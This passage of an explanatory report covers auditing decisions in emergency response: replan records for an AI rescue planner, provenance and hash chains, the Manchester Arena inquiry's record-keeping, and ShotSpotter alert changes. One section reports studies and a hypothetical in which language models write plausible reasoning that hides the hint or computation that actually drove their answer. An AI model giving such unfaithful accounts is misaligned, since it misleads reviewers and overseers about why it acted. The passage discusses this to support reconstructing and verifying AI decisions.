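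Suppose the logging server loses power at 19:14, when the drone has reported the debris and the crew is in the boat. Water has reached the residents' floor. Read literally, the rule stops the program from clearing the southern trip until the server comes back. Letting the program carry on without logging would remove the safeguard when decisions are most hurried and later scrutiny is most likely.

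The rule restricts only the software, so a better policy would let the commander keep giving orders by radio during the outage. The program would still display proposals but could not commit changes. The radio recording and the loggist's notebook would serve as the record. Once the server was running again, someone would add the 19:14 decision as a late entry, with the time of the decision, the time of entry and the reason for the delay, much as JESIP already requires on paper. The service could also make such outages rare by having the program write each record to the command computer first and copy it to the server afterwards.

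Vehicles in motion need a separate exception, because a drone with ten minutes of battery cannot hold its position until someone repairs a server. The service could authorise a short list of protective actions in advance, such as returning to base or avoiding a collision, and let the drone take them while logging only to its onboard memory.

Someone could also use an outage to avoid leaving a record. The system should log when each outage began and ended, and someone outside the operation should check whether outages tend to coincide with disputed decisions.

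### Working out what changed

A replan record has to state what changed, and software can work this out by comparing two plans. The usual measure counts the actions that appear only in the old plan and adds the actions that appear only in the new one. Suppose the original rescue plan had five steps:

1. The boat leaves the jetty.
2. It takes the North Channel to the apartments.
3. The crew collects the residents from the front steps.
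4. The boat returns by the North Channel.
5. The crew hands the residents to an ambulance at the jetty.

A repair replaces steps 2 and 4 with two new steps that use the South Detour. Two actions are removed and two are added, so the distance between the plans is 4. A planner that starts from scratch might instead collect the residents from a rear balcony, take them to a school on the south side and meet the ambulance there. Only the first step stays the same, so the distance is 8. The commander then has twice as many changes to check, and the ambulance crew also needs new instructions.

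Researchers call a new plan's resemblance to the old one plan stability. In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues argued that stability is valuable in itself, and compared replanning from scratch with a program that adapts the existing plan. In one set of runs on a standard logistics problem, adapting the plan changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning from scratch changed 66.0%.

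More recent software shows a similar difference. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took travel itineraries that a traveller had already accepted and cancelled one flight, hotel or attraction in each. The best configuration for full replanning handled 97.0% of 500 cases correctly, and a repair program handled 96.8%. Where they found a workable itinerary, full replanning made about 6.6 edits and kept 65% of the original arrangements, while the repair program made one edit and kept 93%. When several bookings failed at once, however, full replanning had the highest success rate. Flood rescue may be closer to that case, since blocked roads, rising water and lost communications tend to occur together.

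Stability can also conflict with quality. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, treats the conflict as a price: each removed or added action imposes a cost on the people who were relying on the old plan. If computing time is negligible, repair is better when

price per change > (value lost by repairing) / (extra changes from replanning)

Suppose the fresh plan gets the residents to an ambulance six minutes sooner. It involves four more changes than the repair, so the repair is better only if each change loses more than 1.5 minutes to briefing, checking and confusion. Tewari tested the theory by calculation, and the 1.5 minutes here depends on invented figures. A commander could not look up the true time lost per change, but could reasonably say, "Take the slower route, the ambulance is already at the jetty." The record should include that sentence, because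 without it choosing the slower plan looks like a mistake.

Tewari also shows why a short list of changes can mislead. When one step fails, every step that depends on it needs rechecking, even if its wording stays the same. The failure of step 2 affects steps 2 to 5 because a longer trip changes the pick-up time, the fuel needed and the ambulance's wait. If each step in a plan of n steps depends on the one before and is equally likely to fail, a failure affects (n + 1)/2 steps on average, or three in this plan. The display should therefore mark which steps changed and which need rechecking.

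The simple count also ignores order, so a plan that visits two flooded houses in reverse order has a distance of zero from the original, even if someone in the second house is dying. It gives a new radio channel the same weight as a route under a low bridge. Small changes can add up, so the software should compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one that a person reviewed in full.

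### Linking the new route to its sources

The list of changes does not show where the new route came from. Software can record this using *PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard vocabulary for provenance. *PROV-DM* describes provenance using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a plan, a map or a drone report. An activity, such as replanning, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happens, and may be a person, an organisation or a running program.

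The model then links these with a fixed set of relations. The following table applies them to the change of route, with invented times.

| Relation in PROV | The change of route |
|---|---|
| Start, with a trigger | The drone's report of debris sets off replanning at 19:11 |
| Usage | Replanning uses the report, the map and the boat's position |
| Generation | Replanning produces plan version 2 at 19:12 |
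| Revision | Version 2 is a revised form of version 1 |
| Association | The planning program carries out the replanning; the incident commander carries out the approval |
| Delegation | The program acts on behalf of the fire service |
| Invalidation | Version 1 ceases to be valid at 19:16, when the commander approves version 2 |

A reviewer can start from the boat's actual route and follow the links back to the plan, the replanning, the drone report and the flight that produced the report. If the fire service and the police both export their logs in this form, the reviewer can follow the links from one system into the other. The standard uses the word "trigger" for the entity that sets off an activity.

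A service would still need stricter rules than PROV's. PROV makes most times optional, but a replan record is of little use without them. Its delegation relation can link the program to the fire service, but W3C does not specify how much responsibility each bears. The link is also easy to omit. Sharma and Shah (2026) warn in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that audit logs may show each call an AI program made without recording which authority permitted it.

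A more basic limitation is that PROV describes influence and has no relation for "supports" or "contradicts". It can show that replanning used the drone report, but not that the report disproved the forecast. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what AI agents do, stresses that influence and support are different. A false item in a program's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. If the planner had avoided the North Channel because an old map wrongly showed a dam there, the PROV links would be accurate even though the reason was bad. Services could add the missing relations as an extension, or take them from TRACE's fields for evidence and verdicts.

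### How a hash chain exposes an edit

These links can't be trusted if someone can change them later without anyone noticing. TRACE uses append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, so the 0.92 forecast remains in the system after the drone has disproved it. An administrator with direct access to the disk may get around this, so a careful service would add a hash chain, which makes edits detectable.

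A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Simple arithmetic can stand in for a real hash function. We start from 0, and for each entry we multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the entry's number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose the drone's report arrived at 19:11 and someone later changes the time to 19:15 to hide four minutes of delay before the boat left.

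| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Channel support score, 0.28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Debris report, 19:11 (edited to 19:15) | 1911 (1915) | 55 | 59 |
| South Detour cleared, 19:16 | 1916 | 44 | 56 |

If the editor changes only the time, a reviewer who recalculates the second fingerprint gets 59, while the log still contains 55. Replacing the 55 with 59 moves the mismatch to the third entry. To hide the change, the editor would have to rewrite every fingerprint from the edit to the end of the log.

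With this toy arithmetic, the editor could also look for a different number that leaves the same remainder. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible fingerprints that finding a match should be impossible in practice. But anyone who controls the whole log can easily rewrite the rest of the chain. Sending the latest fingerprint to another organisation every few minutes makes such a rewrite detectable. If the ambulance service holds the fingerprint 44 from 19:16, a rewritten log that gives 56 at that point will not match. The outside copy also shows whether someone has cut entries off the end.

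Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing AI agents and found few reports of traces protected against tampering. Their selection was not exhaustive, but the finding suggests that a buyer should ask for this protection instead of assuming the supplier has included it.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the drone operator typed "South Detour" instead of "North Channel", the chain preserves the mistake. If the computer's clock was four minutes slow, the fingerprints will still match even though every recorded time is wrong. Chang and Chang acknowledge a similar limit in their gates, which check that the fields are consistent but cannot detect whether a program has fabricated the evidence in them.

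The chain also cannot show that the log is complete. Suppose a resident rang at 18:55 to say that debris was blocking the channel, and nobody entered the call. The chain would have no gap, because the entry never existed. Only a separate source, such as the telephone system's call list, would reveal the omission. A reviewer should therefore compare the log with recordings and data that other people control, including the drone's video, the radio traffic and the boat's GPS track.

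### Whether the model's stated reason is the real one

A planner built on a language model can also give reasons in prose, such as "I recommend the South Detour because nobody has verified the North Channel." Many models write out longer step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to log and easy for a family or a court to read, but it may not describe what produced the proposal.

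Researchers test this by giving a model a question along with a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, its explanation should mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Chang and Chang's summary, models trained to reason revealed the hint in only a minority of the cases where they had used it. In the flood example, the hint might be a note in the incident file that the chief prefers the southern route. The model could follow the note and then write a sensible paragraph about unverified channels that doesn't mention it.

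Studies of models' internal workings support the same conclusion. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this research, describes how Anthropic traced the computations inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had been given an answer and wrote a plausible chain of reasoning to fit it, without reporting the computation behind the answer. The researchers' diagram of that computation showed the mismatch, which was not visible in the text.

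The text can still be useful. The same review reports that written reasoning has more influence on the answer when the problem demands more computation and when developers have trained the model to reason. Larger models without that training tend to reach their answers without using the text. A model may therefore need written reasoning to coordinate twenty boats but not to choose a route for one. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. But a reviewer usually cannot tell whether a particular paragraph is faithful, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes faithfulness as a highly unstable signal.

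The log should keep the reasoning text and label it as output from the model. It can be a useful lead, especially if it mentions a fact that turns out to be false. It should not be the only evidence of why the program made a proposal. Auditability, for an AI agent, means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, and for that they need what went into the model and what the surrounding software did with the result:

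- the exact inputs, including the operator's instructions, the map version, sensor readings, call notes and anything the model looked up;
- the exact version of the model, and any processing of the data before it reached the model;
- the settings, including those that control how much the output varies at random;
- the alternatives that the planner considered and rejected, with their scores at the time;
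- the rule or threshold that turned the output into a proposal, and the action that followed.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) gives a similar list for software that runs scientific experiments, and notes that many predictive models produce no prose. The flood model, for example, returns only scores. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the W3C vocabulary to cover language models' prompts, responses and decisions, so the same graph can hold these along with the drone report and the commander's approval.

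To record rejected alternatives, the log should contain the options that the software generated and scored before the commander chose, like the three in the flood example. If someone asks a language model afterwards what else it considered, it can invent a list, just as it can invent a reason.

With the inputs saved, a reviewer can test a stated reason. Suppose the model's output gives the drone report as the reason for choosing the South Detour. The reviewer runs the same model version 20 times with the report and 20 times without it. If the model chooses the detour 19 times with the report and 6 times without it, the report mattered. If the counts are 19 and 18, something else probably determined the choice, and the reviewer can try removing the chief's note next. Chang and Chang propose a related check for their own verdicts, which should change when someone removes decisive evidence and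 stay the same when someone only rewords the argument.

Another approach is to use the language model only to extract requirements from the request and have a conventional solver search for a plan that meets them. The full-replanning system that Yuan and colleagues tested did this for travel itineraries. If a rescue planner did the same, the reviewer would check whether the model had extracted the right requirements, such as four passengers and a deadline of 19:45, and could then rerun the solver to see which routes met them.

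Both approaches need access to the original software, which the supplier may have replaced before an inquest or trial begins. A service that buys a planner built on a language model should require the supplier to keep each version available for as long as a review is likely, or run these tests itself in the days after any serious incident and store the results with the log.

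## The Manchester Arena attack: reconstructing commanders' decisions afterwards

A reviewer can rerun a program from its saved inputs, but has to reconstruct a commander's decisions from records and testimony. A suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, and a public inquiry published its full account of the emergency services commanders' decisions more than five years later. AI played no part in the response, but the case shows how much a reviewer can recover from human records made under extreme pressure, and what remains disputed even with 267 witnesses and hundreds of hours of recordings.

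The bomb exploded in the City Room, a foyer outside the arena, and killed 22 people. The second volume of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, covers the emergency response. Saunders concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better, and that there was a remote possibility of saving another, Saffie-Rose Roussos.

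### The decisions that moved or held back responders

Operation Plato is the British plan for a marauding terrorist attack, in which attackers move around killing people. Once the police declare it, they should divide the scene into zones. A hot zone is where they think attackers are, a warm zone is one that attackers might reach, and a cold zone has no known threat. The zones determine which ambulance and fire crews can go in. Inspector Dale Sexton, the Force Duty Officer in the control room of Greater Manchester Police (GMP), was responsible for declaring Operation Plato.

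The inquiry's chronology includes these steps:

| Time | Decision or message |
|---|---|
| 22:31 | The first 999 call reaches GMP |
| 22:34 | Sexton learns of the attack and becomes both silver and gold commander |
| 22:40 | The fire service's duty liaison officer sends crews to muster at a fire station away from the arena |
| 22:43 | Two armed officers make a quick first check of the City Room |
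| 22:47 | Sexton declares Operation Plato |
| 22:50 | The first paramedic at the scene asks for all ambulances to come to Hunts Bank, beside the arena; a senior colleague tells ambulance control to keep a fire station as the rendezvous point |
| 23:00 | Ambulance control sends all vehicles to Hunts Bank |
| 23:15 | Two specialist paramedics enter the City Room, which one other paramedic first entered at 22:53 |
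| 23:39 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room |
| 00:15 | The police silver commander tells a fire service liaison officer about Operation Plato |
| 00:18 | The police silver commander tells the ambulance service's tactical commander |
| 00:36 | The first fire engine reaches the scene |
| 00:54 | A police firearms commander describes the scene as "warm going cold" |

The chronology shows no message to another service about Operation Plato until 88 minutes after it was declared. By then, the last living casualty had been out of the City Room for 36 minutes. The ambulance service's tactical commander had reached police headquarters at 23:12. Three minutes later, the police told her that the attack was a suicide bombing and not a shooting, but she did not hear about Operation Plato for another hour.

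The zones are missing from the record for even longer, with no entry in the chronology before 00:54. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* says the inquiry's 12 key failures included that Sexton and others in GMP did not consider zoning the scene. Meanwhile, unarmed police, arena staff and members of the public carried casualties out on advertising hoardings and crowd barriers. The police bronze commander thought the room was safe enough for rescuers without special protection. Saunders agreed, but found that nobody had asked the commander.

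The Independent reported Saunders's finding that Sexton was right to declare Operation Plato after mistaken reports of gunshots. Even a reasonable decision may need changing within minutes if it rests on a false report. Armed officers had already checked the City Room, but the chronology does not show when Sexton learned the result. Saunders criticised the failure to keep the declaration under review and recommended training on regular reviews. A replan record with an entry for the next review would have prompted someone to check whether the reports of gunfire were still credible.

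### One officer with five jobs

By 22:40, nine minutes after the first call, Sexton, the Force Duty Officer, was also silver commander, gold commander, and tactical and strategic firearms commander. The officer who took over as gold commander heard about the attack at 22:52 and reached headquarters at 23:15. Sexton did not hand over the tactical firearms role until 00:18.

Saunders concluded that he "simply had too much to do". An inspection in 2016 had already warned that the role could become overloaded, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022). Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on lessons from exercises that could have eased the burden.

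Higher-ranking officers could have caught the omission. Nearly all the senior commanders who gave evidence said that it was not their job to check that subordinates had done what they should. Saunders disagreed, writing that if officers had checked as they took up their posts, they could have quickly corrected serious omissions. A log that other commanders can read during the operation would make such a check easier, because they could see a blank beside "ambulance service told" in time to act on it.

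Knowing who held a role does not show that they could perform it. In *Greater Manchester Police officer involved in Manchester Arena bombing response to face* (2025), the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced a misconduct meeting for another senior officer, who had helped to coordinate the tactical response. The officer had allegedly not alerted others to a lack of the skills, experience or knowledge the role required. A reviewer would need training records as well as the approval record to examine such an allegation.

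### What survived from the night

Sexton had a Dictaphone running, and the inquiry cites the transcript for both the declaration at 22:47 and the handover at 00:18. Chief Inspector Mark Dexter, who commanded firearms officers at the scene, also made a recording. Saunders counted the two recordings among the most important pieces of evidence. They preserved conversations and showed how busy and stressed the speakers were, which a written entry rarely does.

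Radio traffic and calls to control rooms were generally recorded. Security cameras showed when people entered or left the building, and police body-worn video helped investigators reconstruct events in the City Room. A team of detectives collected and analysed this material for the inquiry.

The largest gaps were in conversations outside these systems. Senior fire officers made many of their calls on mobile phones, without recording them, and later disagreed about what they had said. Some commanders in the response had a Dictaphone within reach but never used it, or switched it on only briefly, while others didn't have one.

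Some written notes of important phone calls were wrong, and investigators discovered this only because the calls had been recorded. Saunders warned that inaccurate notes can be worse than none, because readers assume they are accurate.

People also inferred reasons from actions. When the police reported a bomb, an operator at North West Fire Control, which took calls and sent out crews for the fire service, rang the duty liaison officer. In 2018, an independent review led by Lord Kerslake reported that the operator had opened the action plan for a bomb and was following its first step. Witness statements repeated this. In August 2020, the control room corrected the account, saying that nobody had opened that plan and that the operator had rung the officer without consulting any plan.

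The plan required this call, so the mistaken explanation seemed correct for more than three years. If the plans were on a computer, a log of which documents staff opened could have settled the question in minutes.

The criminal investigation understandably concentrated on the bombing, and investigators did not ask commanders for statements until Saunders requested them as coroner. Sexton's first witness statement is dated 6 December 2019, two and a half years after the attack.

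### Two reasons for the same silence

On 9 March 2018, GMP's chief constable wrote to Kerslake that the fire service, the ambulance service and the military had learned of Operation Plato within minutes of the declaration. This was untrue, and his deputy corrected it by email on the next working day. The chief constable later called the false statement "a very grave error". Saunders was more concerned that GMP's leaders had not discovered the truth in over nine months.

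Kerslake's report, published that month, attributed the silence to the "intense activity" the Force Duty Officer was managing, as quoted in Police Professional's *Fire service was left in “information vacuum” by GMP in Manchester terror*. The Independent reported that Sexton had already told an internal police inquiry that he was too busy to ring the other services.

He gave a different account to the public inquiry in May 2021, saying that he had deliberately not told the ambulance and fire services about the declaration. According to ITV News' *Arena Inquiry hears police officer did not tell emergency crews terror response* (2021), his reason was that the rules would have made the area a hot zone, so rescuers would have had to leave and the injured would have gone untreated while police dealt with any gunman.

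Saunders did not accept this and found that Sexton had overlooked the task because of the burden of his other responsibilities. When Saunders published that finding in November 2022, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, was already investigating what Sexton had told the various reviews. GMP had referred the matter in June 2021, the month after Sexton gave evidence. The IOPC first decided that he had no case to answer, but the victims' families had a right to a review, and a second decision maker reached the opposite conclusion. IOPC's *Former Greater Manchester Police officer will not face criminal charges for actions* (2024) announced that prosecutors would bring no charges but that he had a case to answer for gross misconduct. The decision sent the matter to a disciplinary panel and was not a finding of guilt.

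The disciplinary case concerns Sexton's later accounts, not his failure to tell the other services. It does not fit easily with Saunders's finding. If Sexton forgot to make the calls, his earlier explanation was roughly right and he had no secret decision to disclose. If he chose not to make them, he did not give the earlier reviews the real reason. A person can also give a mistaken account honestly, particularly years later.

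The missing calls don't settle the dispute over whether the officer forgot to make them or decided not to, because both would have left the same gap in the log. A prompt in the control-room software might have shown which happened. Suppose it had displayed "Tell ambulance and fire?" at 22:47, with buttons for "send" and "hold". If he had pressed "hold" and said "they'll pull the medics out", that would have been good evidence of a decision. If the prompt had gone unanswered for an hour, overload would have been the more likely explanation, though he might still have seen it and chosen to ignore it.

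When someone enters a reason also matters. In an earlier case from the same force, an assistant chief constable authorised a firearms operation in the days before police shot Anthony Grainger in 2012. ITV News' *No action against former Greater Manchester Assistant Chief Constable over Anthony Grainger* (2020) reported that he admitted he had not initially told an inquiry that he had made entries in his firearms log retrospectively. He was alleged to have written them to justify his decision, but the disciplinary case ended without action against him. Software that timestamped each entry would at least have shown when he wrote them.

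### Logs that other services can read

According to the chronology, at 00:15 the police told a fire service liaison officer at their headquarters that Operation Plato was in force. In the same minute, the fire service's incident commander asked North West Fire Control whether the police had declared Operation Plato, and the control room incorrectly said no.

No working radio channel connected all the services' control rooms. At 23:58, staff in the police silver control room tried a proposed shared channel to see who was listening, and fire control replied. Saunders recommended that fire control keep key information in one place, accessible to those who need it. He also wanted the fire service and its control room to agree when fire officers should check the control room's log. Anyone passing on an update should first find out when the recipient last received one. Software could do this by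 marking the entries each commander had not yet opened.

A shared log would have drawbacks. It would have spread the false reports of gunfire faster, and some details of a firearms operation are too sensitive to send to everyone. It also depends on people writing clearly. In March 2026, the Nottingham Inquiry (2026) heard about a control-room log from a later incident in which police had declared Operation Plato. One entry said "at least five units" where the standard format required the number of casualties and the severity of injuries. A witness wondered whether someone had meant to type "five casualties". Another service could have read the entry as a request for five vehicles.

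### Saunders's recommendations and the response

Saunders made seven national recommendations on record-keeping. He wanted everyone who might command a major incident to have a device that records what they say, hear and see, unless there is a good reason against it. He wanted the same equipment to be considered for key control-room staff. He also called for training, for the devices to be used in exercises, and for commanders to give full accounts soon after an incident. The other two recommendations concerned delays in firearms officers' written accounts and whether those officers should routinely wear video cameras.

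None of the seven involves adding note-takers. Saunders expected recording to make written logs less important in some circumstances, but insisted that it could not completely replace timely notes. He thought the ambulance service's 72-hour limit for completing a decision log was too long and should be 24 hours unless there were compelling reasons for delay. NARU's 2024 guidance for ambulance commanders now sets a 24-hour limit.

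Some of the local changes address the failure to pass on information. *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* describes a dedicated radio channel that connects the emergency services and their control rooms at all hours. A fire service liaison officer now sits with the Force Duty Officer during working hours. The liaison officer would not have helped on the night of the attack, because the bomb exploded after 10:30 pm.

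Progress on recording is harder to judge. Saunders monitored only some of the recommendations, requiring progress updates after about three months and witness statements after about six. He monitored each local service's review of its own record-keeping but not the seven national recommendations, so the Home Office and the national training bodies did not have to report to him on whether commanders had received recorders. The College of Policing's 2026 guidance lists body-worn video and recorded calls as supplements to written logs, which is weaker than giving every commander a recorder.

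### Whether logging takes attention from saving lives

Sexton declared Operation Plato 13 minutes after learning of the attack, having already taken command and authorised the use of firearms. Spending one minute logging each of these three decisions would have taken almost a quarter of that time. It is hard to justify asking a commander in his position to write more. A loggist could do the writing, but may not be available in the first few minutes and would still need someone to explain the reasons.

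Recording takes much less effort. Saunders found no evidence that using a Dictaphone would harm anyone's performance, and thought it might lead people to act more deliberately. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because nobody tested how recording affects performance. People who know every word is on record might also say less.

Many commanders did not use their recorders, so relying on someone to remember to switch one on is a weakness. Software could start recording automatically, but it would need a suitable signal. GMP did not declare a major incident until 00:57, so a recorder triggered by that declaration would have missed almost two and a half hours. British Transport Police had declared one at 22:39. A declaration by any service, or the first order to send armed officers, would have been a better signal.

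Automatic capture also moves much of the work to the people who review the recordings. This is reasonable because reviewers have more time than a commander during an attack. But hours of audio are of little use to the next commander at a handover, who needs a short list of current decisions.

The better way to reduce the burden is to have the system create the record automatically when the commander acts. When Sexton declared Operation Plato, one button could have recorded the declaration, notified the other services, logged who opened the message and set a time for review. He would have had fewer calls to remember to make and less to write. The message would need to include the zones, or a note that nobody had set them yet. Otherwise it could cause the withdrawal of rescuers that Sexton said he had feared. Saunders noted that the current rules allow more flexibility in sending staff forward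 than the 2017 rules did, but a commander should still be able to hold the message and give a reason.

### The parts of a reason that software cannot capture

Software can record what was on a commander's screen, whom they called and what they said aloud. These records don't show whether the commander believed a report of gunfire or merely thought it too dangerous to ignore, how much weight they gave each fact, or which options they dismissed without speaking. Sexton's recording covered the disputed period, but Saunders still had to weigh Sexton's testimony against a large body of other evidence.

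A prompt interview can recover some of this. The interviewer could ask for the commander's account before playing the recordings, then let the commander correct it and keep both versions. The first version would show what the commander remembered unaided, and the second would correct times and names. Neither would prove that a stated reason was the real one, but memories have less time to change by the next morning than over two and a half years.

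Forgetting is even harder to document, because a commander who forgets to make a call has no reason for it that anyone could record. At most, a log could show that the reminder was on the screen and nobody responded to it.

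## Gunshot detection alerts: tracing the evidence that sent officers

Mistaken reports of gunshots led to the declaration of Operation Plato in Manchester. In many American cities, police get such reports from microphones as well as from people. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, owned by a California company now called SoundThinking. Its alerts cause replanning on a small scale, because a patrol crew leaves its current task and drives to a location marked on a map. Whether sending the crew was reasonable depends partly on what happened to the evidence between the sound and the dispatch order.

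### From a bang to a patrol car

Much of the public detail about the system comes from the *Amended Complaint* (2022) that the MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights organisation, filed in a lawsuit against Chicago, so it gives one side's account. Chicago had about 15 to 20 sensors per square mile, mostly high on lampposts and buildings. The sensors listen continuously, and each stores 30 hours of audio. When a sensor picks up a loud, sudden noise, it sends a clip to the company's computers. Anyone who wants the surrounding audio has to save it before the sensor records over it.

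The software then works out where the sound came from. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so if one sensor detects a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. The points on the map that fit this difference form a curve. A third sensor gives another curve, and the source should lie where the two cross. Extra sensors help expose errors, such as an echo that arrives a tenth of a second late and adds about 34 metres to one of the distances.

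In *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment*, Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues (2021), who all worked for ShotSpotter, analysed test shots that the company had fired in Pittsburgh. Because the test used known gunshots, it measured how well the system locates gunfire, not how well it tells gunfire from fireworks. With six or more sensors, they located 96% of shots to within 15 metres. They tried several algorithms and reported the best results. A log should name the algorithm and sensors used for each set of coordinates, since changing either can shift the estimated location.

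A second algorithm classifies the sound by turning the audio into a set of images and comparing their patterns with those of labelled examples. According to the MacArthur Justice Center, which cites a technical paper by ShotSpotter employees, some of the images show recent incidents nearby instead of the sound. This could improve accuracy, because shootings cluster. But if the earlier alerts were false, they could make another false alert more likely.

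An employee then listens to the clip and decides whether to alert the police. The whole process usually takes less than a minute. The employee can change the label, the location or the number of shots, and the company has said its reviewers overrule the computer's label about 10% of the time. A record of only the final label would not show these changes.

In Chicago, a police analyst then reported the alert to the city's emergency communications office, which gave it an event number and dispatched officers, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Some officers could also respond directly from a phone app. The inspector general warned that these transfers could alter the alert's location. Of 50,176 alerts, 929 had location data that the auditors could not map even after cleaning it. Information about uncertainty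 could also be lost at this stage. The MacArthur Justice Center alleges that Chicago police gave "probable gunshot" the same priority as "gunshot".

An alert can still change after officers have left the scene. In a case about the shooting of a federal agent, ShotSpotter first detected two shots, then found five more after Chicago police asked it to search again. Its engineer Paul Greene testified that such requests came "on a semiregular basis" from all its customers. In another case, he said that employees changed classifications on a customer's instruction "all the time", although the company had refused some requests. The Delaware Superior Court's *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022) quotes both statements.

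A second search can find real shots that the first missed, but shots found an hour later cannot have been the reason for sending officers. A court also needs to know that the police asked for the search. In the second case, the lawyer asked Greene about a note in the company's records, which showed that an employee had changed the label at the customer's instruction. Without that note, the lawyer would have had much less to ask about.

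### What the audits counted

The Chicago inspector general examined alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded a likely gun-related crime after 4,556 of the 50,176 alerts, or 9.1%. The figure rises to 10.9% if the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome are left out. The count included every homicide, some of which may not have involved a gun.

SoundThinking objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general had incomplete data and audited how the police used the tool, not how well it worked. Both points are fair, but the missing data are also a finding, because the city could not say how one alert in six had ended.

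New York's auditors separated the outcomes more carefully. In June 2024, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* divided the 940 alerts of June 2023 into three groups:

| Outcome | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Police had evidence such as a gun, ballistics, video, a victim, an eyewitness or a 911 call | 122 | 13% |
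| Unconfirmed | Police lacked the evidence to confirm a shot | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | Police concluded that the alert was false, for example because of firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

If the police sorted the first and last groups correctly, the share of alerts caused by real gunfire was between 13% and 95%. The police could not narrow that range because they did not track whether later evidence confirmed an alert. Even a "confirmed" alert may not have been gunfire, since a resident who mistakes a firecracker for a gun may also call 911.

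Finding nothing at the scene makes it more likely that an alert was false, but does not prove it. As with the empty search of the park, how much more likely depends on the detection probability. Suppose an alert has a 0.80 chance of being gunfire. If officers would find evidence of a real shot only 30% of the time, because it is dark and casings roll under cars, a fruitless search lowers the chance to 0.74. If they would find evidence 90% of the time, it falls to 0.29. An entry that reads "nothing found" is therefore of little use without some record of how long and how thoroughly officers searched.

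Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) reported ShotSpotter's claim of 97% accuracy. The MacArthur Justice Center alleges that this figure counts every alert as correct unless a police force complains and the company accepts the complaint. If so, the figure partly measures how often police complain. Chicago police reported no false alerts in nearly six months of 2021, according to a company document that the centre cites.

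New York's contract ignored false alerts altogether. It required a score of at least 90%, where

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed or wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts and failed to report 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90% without detecting any more shootings. There is no evidence that the company did this, but a commander who saw the score in a replan record could not tell from it how often alerts are false.

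The New York police rejected confirmed shootings as a measure, arguing that the system brings officers to victims sooner and locates gunfire better than 911 calls alone. The company also told Smart Cities Dive that the audit had used the wrong metrics. The auditors did find that responses were 1 minute 38 seconds faster on average. Faster responses are a benefit, but a court cannot use them to decide how much weight to give a particular alert.

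Newer figures from other cities use yet more definitions. Hoodline (2026) reported on a New Orleans pilot in which 24.3% of 1,010 incidents between June 2025 and February 2026 led to a formal police report. The police there advised against a long-term contract. *Only 24% of New Bedford ShotSpotter alerts confirmed as gunshots* (The New Bedford Light, 2026) gives a similar percentage, but for confirmed gunshots rather than police reports. New Bedford, Massachusetts, also left some outcomes blank and withheld other data because staff had entered them inconsistently. These rates are therefore a poor basis for comparing how well the cities' sensors work.

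Cities still disagree about whether to pay for ShotSpotter. Chicago switched it off in September 2024 and then sought proposals for a replacement with 95% accuracy. New York's comptroller refused to register a contract extension (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*), although SoundThinking (2026) reported income in early 2025 from renewing two delayed contracts with the city's police. Detroit extended its contract in mid-2026, according to Kurrant's *Detroit City Council Extends ShotSpotter Contract Amid Cost and Privacy Debate*. A Detroit council member had asked in May for a list of wrongful arrests and lawsuits involving alerts, but had received no answer by 1 June, News From The States reported.

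### The prosecution of Michael Williams

On 31 May 2020, Michael Williams gave a lift to Safarian Herring, a 25-year-old from his Chicago neighbourhood. Someone shot Herring during the journey, and Williams drove him to hospital, where he died a few days later. Williams told police that another vehicle had pulled up and that the shot came from outside. Police arrested Williams that August, and prosecutors charged him with murder.

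Prosecutors argued that Williams had fired inside his car, relying on video of the car at a junction and on a ShotSpotter alert. *Police jailed a man for murder; algorithm was key evidence* (2021), an Associated Press investigation published in The Independent, found two changes in the company's records. The software had first labelled the sound a firecracker, and an employee had relabelled it a gunshot. An engineer had later changed the alert's street address to one about a mile away, on the street where Williams was driving.

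ShotSpotter changed the address but not the coordinates. The change looked like an attempt to fit the evidence to the accusation, and the news site VICE wrongly reported that the company had moved the coordinates. In its *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022), ShotSpotter produced both reports, and their maps and coordinates showed the same junction at the edge of a large park. The company explained that the software had converted the coordinates into the park's official address, about a mile away, and that the engineer had corrected this for the forensic report.

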